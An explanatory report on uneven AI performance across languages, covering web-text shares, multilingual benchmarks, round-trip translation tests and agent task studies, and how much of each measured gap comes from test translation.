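# How AI systems perform on non-English and non-Western data: evidence of uneven failure across languages, scripts and populations

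## What does it mean for an AI system to fail unevenly?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system fails unevenly when it makes more mistakes, or more harmful ones, for some languages, writing systems or groups of people than for others. A chatbot might explain a tax rule correctly in English but get it wrong in Telugu, a language of southern India with about 96 million speakers. The size of these differences depends heavily on the system, the language and the task, and also on how they are measured. Nearly all AI systems learn from examples, whether they answer questions, transcribe speech, mark essays or match faces in photographs. A large share of those examples is in English or comes from North America and Europe.

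### Learning from examples

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts out as an enormous set of numbers that contains no information about any language. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has learned spelling, grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Systems that handle speech or images learn in a broadly similar way, for instance from recordings with transcripts or photographs with labels.

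Training a system on examples does not guarantee good results on material unlike those examples. Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*, meaning that the data a system is used on come from a different source, or in a different mix, than the data it learned from. A speech recogniser trained on American newsreaders faces distribution shift when it takes calls in Glasgow or Lagos, even though everyone is speaking English. The shift may not reduce performance much. Arithmetic is the same in Czech as in English, so a model can use much of what it learned in one language when working in the other. But its training data must still include Czech word endings and the name of the Czech tax form for it to learn them.

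Training also tends to favour plentiful data, because it usually works by lowering the average error across all examples. If 0.02% of the examples are in Telugu, cutting the model's error on them from 40 points to 20 lowers the average by 0.004 points (20 × 0.0002). Cutting the error on everything else by 0.004 points would lower the average just as much. Developers can offset this by training on the scarce text more often, but they are limited to the text that has been collected.

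The amount of text available in a language does seem to affect how well models handle it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 language models on grammar and translation in 30 languages. Translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of the web (0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). The penalty for languages with little text online shrank with successive model releases.

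### How much text each language has

The usual measure is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Common Crawl acknowledged in 2024 that its data had always leaned towards English. In *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) give the shares for the seven languages in which they tested language models on teaching tasks. The last column here is calculated by dividing their figures.

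| Language | Script | Share of Common Crawl, March 2025 | Speakers (millions) | English text per speaker, as a multiple of this language's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 42.8% | 1,500 | 1 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 0.62% | 39 | 1.8 |
| Czech | Latin | 0.10% (probably an error) | 12 | 3.4 (likewise) |
| Farsi | Arabic | 0.74% | 127 | 4.9 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.68% | 411 | 17 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.20% | 609 | 87 |
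| Telugu | Telugu | 0.02% | 96 | 137 |

For English, 42.8% divided by 1,500 million speakers gives 0.0285% of the archive per million. For Telugu, 0.02% divided by 96 million gives about 0.00021%. English therefore has roughly 137 times as much text per speaker. Telugu's 0.02% is a rounded figure that could stand for anything from 0.015% to 0.025%, so the true ratio could be anywhere between about 110 and 180. Burkert and colleagues also warn that the software that sorts the archive by language probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, which would make the real difference smaller. However, the 1,500 million includes people who speak English as a second language, which makes the difference look smaller than it would if only native speakers were counted.

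The Czech row in Gupta and colleagues' table is almost certainly wrong. Burkert and colleagues list Czech at 1.15% in a 2026 crawl, more than ten times the figure in that row, and W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* has it at 0.9% of websites in August 2026. The row also lists 566 million Wikipedia articles for Czech, against just under 7 million for English, so one or two mistakes seem the most likely explanation. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large collection of cleaned web text in languages other than English, contains 35.5 billion words of Czech and 0.89 billion of Telugu, or around 3,000 words for each Czech speaker and nine for each Telugu speaker. Languages divide their words differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. On Burkert and colleagues' figures, Czech has about four times as much web text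 per speaker as English.

A language can be common on the web but scarce in a particular model's training data, so web share is only a proxy for what a model was trained on. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), French made up 1.8% of the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and German 1.5%. Every other language apart from English was below 1%. French and German have much larger shares of the 2026 crawl, at 4.6% and 6.0%.

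In August 2026, the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses for the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. The languages of wealthy countries are well represented, while those of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) had described the same divide in May.

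The claim that English makes up half the web is disputed. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, a count by an observatory of linguistic diversity online that rests partly on estimates, puts English at about 20% of web pages, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at 3.8%. By those figures, English has about twice as much text per speaker as Hindi, compared with 87 times as much by the Common Crawl figures. The disagreement matters less for AI than for research on the web itself, because a model trained on the crawl can't learn from pages that no crawler fetched.

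A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. The cut-off is a matter of judgement. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sets it at 0.1% of Common Crawl, which makes Telugu, Urdu, Swahili and Burmese low-resource. The same paper lists Bengali as medium-resource in one place and low-resource in another. *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a collection of training material for European languages, bases its cut-off on the volume of clean text and rates Maltese as medium, while Burkert and colleagues place Maltese in their lowest tier. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) also includes poor quality in the definition, meaning that the text that does exist may represent the language and its speakers badly.

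### Four differences that people run together

People often use "non-English", "non-Latin", "non-Western" and "under-represented" as if they meant the same thing. These properties overlap, but a system can handle data with one and fail on data with another, and the remedies differ.

Japanese and German each make up between 5% and 6% of the 2026 crawl, so a language other than English is not necessarily scarce. An unfamiliar *script*, or writing system, does not imply scarcity either. The two largest languages in *FineWeb2* are Russian, in Cyrillic, and Mandarin Chinese, with 589 billion and 544 billion words. Many scarce languages use the Latin alphabet. For example, Burkert and colleagues put Albanian at 0.053% of the archive, Maltese and Kinyarwanda at 0.003% each, and Fijian at 0.0001%. Script can still cause separate problems through tokenizers, which cut text into pieces before a model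 processes it.

Some European languages also have little data, including Maltese and Albanian, as well as Faroese, Luxembourgish and Sardinian, all of which *EuroAlpaca* rates as low-resource. Czech is not low-resource, although it may seem like an obvious example.

The Philippines is the clearest case of how a model can process a language and still misunderstand the culture of the people writing in it. Tagalog has around 80 million speakers but makes up 0.010% of the archive. English has about 220 times as much text per speaker, a wider gap than with Telugu. Burkert and colleagues explain that this is because the Philippine internet is mostly in English. If a Filipino writes a blog post in English about a family wedding, it counts as English text in Latin script. A model may parse every sentence of it and still misunderstand the godparents' role, and more Tagalog text would not necessarily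 fix that.

Training data can also leave out people whose language it includes. Swahili in the inland Democratic Republic of the Congo differs from Swahili on the Kenyan coast, as the Center for Global Development points out, and many people mix several languages as they talk. A model that lists Swahili as a supported language may have been trained mostly on one variety. The same thing happens within English. A system that reads school essays may be trained on plenty of English, but perhaps not much like the English of a student whose first language is Telugu. Collections of photographs can leave people out regardless of language, depending on whose faces they include.

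### Measuring a difference

The simplest measure is the *cross-lingual gap*, a system's score in English minus its score on the same task in another language. A model that gets 90% in English and 78% in Swahili has a gap of 12 percentage points.

It is hard to give a model the same task in different languages. Most researchers use a *translated test*, written in one language, usually English, and then translated into the others. The questions match, but a clumsy translation can lower the score by itself, and the content still reflects what the original writers thought worth asking. Alternatively, people who know the language and its culture can write a *locally written test*, which catches errors that a test translated from English would miss. For their grammar task, Burkert and colleagues had three professional linguists per language write sentences based on rules that English lacks. In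 one Finnish example, "to Thailand" should be *Thaimaahan*, but three of five models accepted the incorrect *Thaimaaseen*. Because each language has its own questions, scores on locally written tests are harder to compare across languages.

Grading raises a similar difficulty. Many researchers now use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, and the judge may be weak in the same languages as the model it grades. Burkert and colleagues avoided this by having models translate an English text into another language and back, so the judges only had to compare two English texts.

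Even a sound test can mislead if its results are combined into one number. Suppose a city office tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about housing benefit, 900 in the majority language and 100 in a minority language. The chatbot answers 950 correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%. But it gets 880 of the 900 majority-language questions right (97.8%) and only 70 of the 100 minority-language questions (70%). The minority-language questions make up a tenth of the test but account for 30 of the 50 mistakes. If the developers then fix all 20 mistakes in the majority language, overall accuracy rises to 97%, while accuracy in the minority language stays at 70%.

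Reporting the two scores separately is *disaggregated evaluation*, which means giving results for each language or group instead of one average. It takes more data than people expect. A score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way on a test of 100 questions, and nearly thirty on a test of ten. A test that samples users proportionally will often include too few people from a small group to measure reliably how the system performs for them. Burkert and colleagues use 100 grammar sentences for each language, whether Fijian or English, and complain that most existing tests omit languages like Fijian or include them only in an average.

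### The same score, a different mistake

Two groups can have identical accuracy and still fare very differently, because accuracy counts every mistake as equal. The grammar test shows how far this can go. Half of the 100 sentences in each language contain an error and half do not, and the model has to say whether anything is wrong. A program that always answers "yes" gets 50% right. So does a program that always answers "no". The first condemns every correct sentence, while the second lets every error through. (The real models leaned towards letting errors through.)

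The two programs differ in their *false positive rate*, the share of innocent or non-matching cases that a system wrongly flags. It is 100% for the first and zero for the second. The same measure applies to a detector that checks students' essays for cheating. If it flags 5 of 100 honest students, its false positive rate is 5%, however many cheats it catches. If the rate is 1% for students writing in their first language and 15% for the others, honest students in the second group are 15 times as likely to be falsely accused, and the detector's overall accuracy might barely reflect the difference.

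A wrong answer can lead someone who relies on it to miss a deadline or take the wrong dose. An *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, calendars and search, may also take a wrong action itself, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

The system may also provide no service at all. It may not support the language, it may return a blank reply, or it may respond with a *refusal*, meaning it declines to answer a request it classifies as harmful. Burkert and colleagues got blank replies to fewer than 3 of every 10,000 grammar questions, but Basque alone accounted for about a third of them. They scored a blank as a wrong answer, which is reasonable in a grammar test. At the benefits office, a wrong answer can be worse than a blank, because a person who gets no reply can ask somebody else, while a person who is confidently given the wrong deadline may not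 find out until the date has passed.

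## How much worse do language models answer in other languages?

On questions with a single right answer, the strongest language models of 2026 do almost as well in Thai, Hindi or Swahili as they do in English. The gap is typically under four percentage points, and often under one in the largest languages. It is wider when the models have to quote accurately from a passage or write in a language with little text online. Smaller and older models can lose more than half their accuracy outside English.

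### School mathematics, science and reading

Some of the best evidence comes from Southeast Asia, a region of about 700 million people. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 12 of its languages, using existing tests and hiring professional translators where a language was missing. The test set for each language includes 250 school-level maths word problems, 735 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 1,190 questions about short passages, as well as summarising and translation tasks.

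Han and colleagues class Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource, and Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese as low-resource. These labels are loose, since Filipino is a standardised form of Tagalog, which is scarce online, and Malay is so close to Indonesian that a model can apply much of what it learned from one to the other. The table compares English with the average for the eight low-resource languages. The last four models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and the number before the B is their size in billions of adjustable numbers.

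| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Science, English | Science, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
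| Gemma-3-12B | 92.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 84.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 24.5 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash loses 2.8 points in mathematics and 0.4 in science. An earlier model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed above 92% in mathematics and 83% in science in all 12 languages. Han and colleagues did this work at Google, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scores almost as well, so near parity isn't limited to Google's models.

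A gap of 2.8 points may be due to translation errors. Native speakers who checked a sample of the translated mathematics problems found about 9% of them inaccurate, and a model that correctly solves a mistranslated problem can be marked wrong.

The gap is larger in reading, between six and eight points for the three leading models. In this task the model has to copy its answer word for word from the passage, and the score measures how many words that answer shares with the expected one. Burmese, Khmer and Lao score lowest, partly because they have their own numerals and models often write Western digits even where the passage doesn't. This counts as a mismatch, although a Khmer reader would probably understand the answer. GPT-5.6-Luna scored low in English for a similar reason, as it tended to paraphrase when it should have copied.

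The same three languages had the lowest summarisation scores. But the Burmese score is based on only 69 articles, which differ from the English ones, so some of the difference in scores may come from the articles.

Other errors are clearly linguistic. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, but "body" in Cebuano, a related language with more speakers. Some models working through Ilocano word problems about weeks began reasoning about health instead. Han and colleagues didn't find this to be the main source of errors, but they suspect that models could also confuse other closely related languages, such as Thai and Lao.

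### Harder mathematics

School word problems are easy for current models, so scores bunch near the top and gaps between languages are hard to see. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on problems from school level to mathematical olympiads in 18 under-represented languages. These range from Hindi, with 600 million native speakers, to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 7,000. Translation software produced a first draft, and native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science corrected it. For Uzbek and Kazakh, they revised all 500 problems.

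On average, the models scored 2.15 points lower in these languages than in four well-resourced ones. The gap ranged from 0.67 points for Greek and Polish to 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia. The results tracked the digital data available for a language (rank correlation 0.65), as they did in Burkert and colleagues' tests. Amharic had a larger gap than Greek despite having more than twice as many native speakers.

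These gaps look smaller than they are because of how the overall score works. The test has four levels of difficulty, and each level counts twice as much as the one below:

score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15

Here a₁ is the percentage of the easiest problems that a model solves and a₄ the percentage of the hardest. Suppose a model solves 90% of the easiest problems, 50% at the second level, 10% at the third and 5% at the fourth. Its score is (90 + 100 + 40 + 40) / 15 = 18. If it solves only 60% of the easiest problems in Amharic but does as well as before on the rest, its score falls to 16. An average gap of 2.15 points could therefore come from a serious failure at ordinary school mathematics or from a slight loss at every level.

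Hämmerl and colleagues also capped each answer at 2,000 tokens, and models often hit the limit before finishing. This lowered scores in every language, which further narrowed the gap between languages, since a model that scores 5 in English can't lose more than 5 points in Amharic. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often reached correct answers in far fewer tokens, and their scores varied much less across languages than those of the small models.

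Switching to English doesn't reliably improve a model's answers. Han and colleagues found that telling a model to reason in English either helped or made no difference, with the clearest benefit in science. In *PluraMath*, a similar instruction did little to improve most models' results, and translating the problem back into a well-resourced language first didn't help much either.

### Scores from developers

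Developers also test their own models, usually on general knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for people who build products on its Claude models, gives results in 14 languages besides English. The test is Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from school to professional level. Each result is a percentage of the same model's English score.

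Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reaches 99.8% of its English score in Spanish, 99.4% in Hindi, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin. The English score can't exceed 100%, so the gap in Yoruba is at most 1.5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a lighter model, reaches 94.0% of its English score in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, covering older Claude models, reported 46.1% to 78.9% for Yoruba. Those models were tested on a different translation of the exam, so the comparison is rough, but the change in translation is unlikely to explain an improvement this large.

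Anthropic made two choices that make the current figures look better. It ran the models at their maximum effort setting, which costs more than many users will pay. It also left out questions that a safety filter blocked or that went unanswered. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions behind a score, which is more than Fable's gap in Yoruba.

A developer can also publish a multilingual result that doesn't reveal any gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the capabilities and safety report released with the model, gives an average of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU but no breakdown by language. Anthropic compared English with some low-resource languages in the card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and described this as a first.

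### Languages that beat English

English isn't always a model's best language. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three older models short scenarios such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. The correct answer was yes. Linguists adapted 40 of these items from English into 11 other languages, each working in their native language. The models answered the whole set 40 times in each language, and 40 native speakers of each language, 480 people in total, took the same test.

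GPT-4o answered about 94% of questions correctly in Spanish and 92% in Catalan, but 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3 got 93% in Italian and 75% in English. Only Grok-3 did as well in English as in any other language, at 91%. Catalan has around four million native speakers and far less text online than English, so the amount of text alone can't explain GPT-4o's ten-point advantage in Catalan.

People still did better than the models. They averaged between 94% and 98% across languages and were significantly more accurate in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, which were statistical ties. The widest difference was in Japanese, where people scored 98% and the models scored between 51% and 59%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

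Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the low scores in Japanese and Greek reflect a combination of script and limited data. Limited data seems an unlikely explanation for Japanese, which makes up more than 5% of the 2026 web crawl. The test is also narrow. Every scenario follows the same pattern of clauses joined by "and", and the models had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Claude Fable 5.2, which did reason before answering, reached 99.5% of its English score in Japanese on Global-MMLU. That is a different task, but the score suggests that the Japanese result may not hold for current models.

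### Translating there and back

A model can do well on a multiple-choice exam in Yoruba and still write the language badly. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that the popular multilingual tests mostly measure mathematics and factual recall. They compared three open-weight models, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that doesn't. Scores on a translated mathematics contest correlated strongly with scores on an English one (0.94) but hardly at all (−0.09) with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

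Skorobogat and colleagues also classified one model's mistakes on the translated contest in 11 languages. Most were errors of logic or calculation rather than comprehension, and in French, Russian and Thai all of them were.

Scores on translated mathematics problems partly reflect mathematical ability, so they are a poor way to rank models' language skills. This is less of a problem for the cross-lingual gap, which is the difference between one model's scores in two languages, because subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of mathematical ability. But when a model can solve nearly every problem in both languages, the gap disappears, however badly the model writes in one of them.

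Round-trip translation, the method Burkert and colleagues used, tests the writing more directly. The model translates an English text into another language and then back into English. If something is lost or changed, the model made a mistake in at least one of the two translations. This method doesn't require anyone to write a reference translation in Hausa, for example.

Skorobogat and colleagues made the test harder by translating each text through four languages, instead of one, before translating it back. On the African route, a text goes from English into Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, then back into English. The South American route runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The test has eight routes and 200 texts, including academic abstracts, slang and passages whose meaning is partly implied. A model judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts 1 point for an error that doesn't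 affect understanding, 5 for a significant change of meaning and 25 for a hallucination or a complete loss of meaning. A text passes if it scores at least 80. The table gives the percentage that passed.

| Model | Well-resourced routes (average of 3) | Medium-resource routes (average of 3) | African route | South American route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
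| Gemma-4-31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi-K2 (reasoning) | 84.0 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The top four models score within eight points of each other on the well-resourced routes, which run through East Asia, Central Europe and the Near East. On the African and South American routes combined, Gemini-3-Flash averages 59.2% and the next best model, Gemma-4-31B, averages 32.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's pass rate drops from about 80% of texts to about 1%.

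Five successive translations magnify small differences between models. If a model succeeded 95% of the time at each step, independently of the others, 77% of its texts would pass all five. At 90% per step, 59% would. Those figures are close to the results of Gemini-3-Flash and Gemma-4-31B on the African route, so the difference between them on a single translation may be nearer to 5 points than to 18.5. The weaker models would still do poorly on a single translation. Under the same assumptions, Kimi-K2's 5% pass rate implies that it failed about 45% of the time at each step. In practice, the failures probably cluster in the lowest-resource languages. Spanish is unlikely to be the weak point of the South American route, but the test can't show whether Quechua or Guarani causes more of the failures.

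An old objection to the method is that a bad translation can look fine once it is translated back into English. Early translation systems could pass by copying words unchanged. A model might also write an awkward sentence in Amharic and then fix it when translating back. Skorobogat and colleagues tested for this with 60 sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar. The models ranked much as they had before, and the stronger ones often kept awkward phrasing instead of repairing it. But the judge is still given only the English, so an Amharic sentence that is stilted, or too familiar for a letter to an official, can pass.

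The evidence that the test matches users' experience also comes only from large languages. Round-trip scores correlated at 0.94 with LMArena ratings across six model versions and seven languages: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Nobody has shown the same agreement for Hausa or Guarani. The drop in scores on those routes is too large to dismiss, but its exact size depends on a judge and a pass mark that Skorobogat and colleagues could check against users' ratings only in the large languages.

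### Choosing a model by its English score

Leading models now answer almost as well in the largest languages as they do in English. The gaps are wide in small languages and among weaker models, and widest when a weaker model answers in a small language. This matters for a school or clinic that wants a free model it can run on its own computers, because it will often have to choose among smaller, weaker models.

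Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, are nearly tied on Han and colleagues' mathematics problems in English, at 93.2% and 92.8%. In the eight low-resource languages, Qwen falls to 36.2% and Gemma to 77.2%. Llama-3.1-8B does worse still in science, scoring 24.5%, about the same as guessing among four options. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 both date from 2024, and newer small models may do better.

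Models adapted for the region don't necessarily do better either. SEA-LION-v4-27B, which its developers tuned for Southeast Asian languages, scored 83.8% in mathematics in the low-resource group, against 83.6% for the general-purpose Gemma-3-27B. Sailor2-20B, another regional model, matched Gemma-3-12B in mathematics but scored 34.3% in science, against Gemma's 63.6%. A buyer who compared Qwen and Gemma only on English mathematics would have had no reason to prefer Gemma, and would have discovered the 41-point difference only after using one of them in Lao or Ilocano.

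## Does the gap persist when AI agents carry out tasks, and how much of it comes from the test?

Agents complete fewer tasks in other languages than in English, even in languages with plenty of available text, such as German and Spanish. In an August 2026 study by Meta, the gap ranged from about 9 to 18 percentage points. For the strongest model, a little over half of the gap came from the model's own mistakes, and most of the rest came from errors in translating the test.

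An agent has more chances to go wrong than a model that only answers a question, because misreading one word at any step can spoil the result. To rearrange a meeting, for example, an agent may have to find an email, look up a contact, check the calendar and write a reply.

### A simulated phone

The Meta study, *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), translated an English test of AI agents into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Turkish, Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. They use five writing systems, but all ten are large languages, so the results don't cover low-resource languages.

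The agent operates a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, which hold the data of an invented person. In one task, it must save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email the broker. There are 160 tasks for each of four abilities: carrying out a series of actions, searching for information, adapting when circumstances change, and noticing that an instruction is ambiguous. A program compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a contact, with a list of the correct actions. A model judge checks any free text.

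Seven models each tried every task three times. The main score, *pass@3*, is the percentage of tasks that a model solved at least once.

| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
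| Qwen-3.6-35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Claude scored higher in the other ten languages than any rival did in English, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. It averaged 79.4% in Spanish and 69.5% in Japanese. Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi were generally the hardest languages, but Claude scored the same in Mandarin as in German and Italian (71.4%).

More reasoning didn't remove the gap. When Caciolai and colleagues reran Claude in Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two of its highest effort settings, the average gap was 9.2 points at the lower of the two and 7.8 at the higher.

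### One success in three, or three in three

Pass@3 is a generous score because it counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A model with an independent 70% chance of solving a task on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), but would succeed all three times only 34% of the time (0.7³). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to solve the same tasks each time, but the choice of score still changes the size of Claude's gap.

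| Claude Opus 4.7 | English | Ten other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in three attempts | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| Average single attempt | 71.3 | 57.3 | 14.0 |
| Solved all three times | 57.4 | 39.9 | 17.5 |

Claude can therefore do most of these tasks in other languages, but much less reliably. This matters because people usually give an instruction once, and retrying doesn't undo a mistake such as deleting the wrong contact.

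The pattern doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5.4's gap is almost 10 points on both the first and the last measure. But its scores are lower on the stricter measure, so the gap is proportionally larger there. The share of tasks it solved every time fell by about a quarter, from 37% to 28%.

### More looking, less doing

Caciolai and colleagues compared the steps that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-2.6 took in each language. Outside English, all three spent a larger share of their steps looking things up and a smaller share on actions that change something. The share of these actions fell from 32.1% in English to 29.9% in other languages for Claude, and from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4.

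GPT-5.4 took about 22% more steps in languages other than English, but this doesn't explain its failures, since it took just as many extra steps on the tasks it still solved. Claude took fewer steps on the tasks it no longer solved, which suggests that it stopped too early.

Most of the additional failures in other languages came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing an inadequate reply. Errors such as inviting the wrong people to a meeting were hardly more common than in English. Some of the failures for taking the wrong number of actions were harmless. For example, an agent that forgot a guest, deleted the event and created it again correctly would fail for taking too many actions.

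### Dividing the gap

Caciolai and colleagues examined Claude's failures to find out how much of the gap came from the test. They removed runs that had crashed. A language model then compared each remaining failure with a successful English attempt at the same task and judged whether the agent, the translation or the grading had caused it.

| Claude's failures | Model failure | Translation defect | Grading error |
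|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it never solved in the other language | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Tasks it solved in some attempts | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Both, weighted by number of failed attempts | 55.4% | 34.5% | 10.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 50.3–60.7% | 29.5–39.1% | 7.1–13.5% |

A bad translation tends to make every attempt fail, while a careless slip affects only some, so the researchers would have blamed translation for most of the gap if they had looked only at complete failures. Using the weighted shares, Claude's 14-point gap on a single attempt breaks down into roughly 8 points from the model, 5 from translation and 1 from grading.

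Five linguists checked a sample of these verdicts and confirmed 128 of the 140 they could decide, or 91%. However, they could see each verdict before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. In Japanese, they confirmed only 15 of 22, and several of the verdicts they rejected had attributed to the agent what they considered a translation defect. The model's share also varies by language, from 40% in Italian to 77% in Turkish, although each figure is based on only about 15 tasks.

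In one task, Claude had to find events "whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese translations used words for job titles, so Claude searched for people's positions, found nothing and failed all three attempts in each language. The Indonesian translation also used the wrong word for "titles", but Claude interpreted it correctly and succeeded every time.

Other cases are harder to classify. In one, the user asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when the phone held two American contacts. In English, "contact" is singular, and Claude asked which one. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, the word can mean one contact or several, and Claude deleted both in every attempt. Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation defect because the translation no longer shows that the user meant one contact. But a Japanese speaker might well phrase the request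 that way, and a careful assistant would ask before deleting two contacts. If this counted as a model failure, the model's share of the gap would be higher.

The grading also contained errors. The model judge marked one Spanish attempt as failed for misspelling the name Dupont as "Dupon", but the agent had never written "Dupon". Still, the judge agreed closely with human graders in every language. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.97 in English and lowest in Turkish, at 0.89.

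When an AI model judges answers, its general ability may matter more than the language. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 22 models choose the better of two answers about an image in 25 languages. GPT-5 was right 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and did no better in English.

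Caciolai and colleagues also estimate that translation made only 6.4% of combinations of task and language impossible. This figure understates its effect, because a misleading sentence can make a task harder without making it impossible. In a separate experiment, they replaced the original translations, made by Google's Gemma-4-31B, with weaker ones made by Qwen-3.6-27B. Scores fell by about four points, whether the agent was Gemma or Qwen.

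### Correcting the translation

Another way to estimate the effect of translation is to correct the translation and rerun the test. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) did this for 165 tasks that require web searches, calculations or reading files. Linguists revised a machine-translated version in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, and changed more than 80% of the tasks in every language. The last column is calculated from the average scores.

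| Model | English | Machine translation | Corrected translation | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7 | 38.9 | 58.3 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 41.1 | 62.5 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 52% |

By this measure, the test accounted for between 50% and 70% of the gap, compared with about 45% in the Meta study (translation and grading combined). One reason is that grading requires an exact answer, so every agent fails when the answer key is wrong. In one task, the correct answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub. Awkward phrasing had less effect. Correcting a task changed Gemini's result 68% of the time when linguists had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, compared with 41% when they had flagged the style.

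Kim and colleagues work for a translation company, which has an interest in showing that machine translation isn't enough. Their linguists also adapted some tasks to local conditions, which may have made those tasks easier. Still, large gaps remained after the corrections. Claude scored 30.3 points lower in Arabic than in English, although GPT-5.4 came within 3.1 points of its English score in German.

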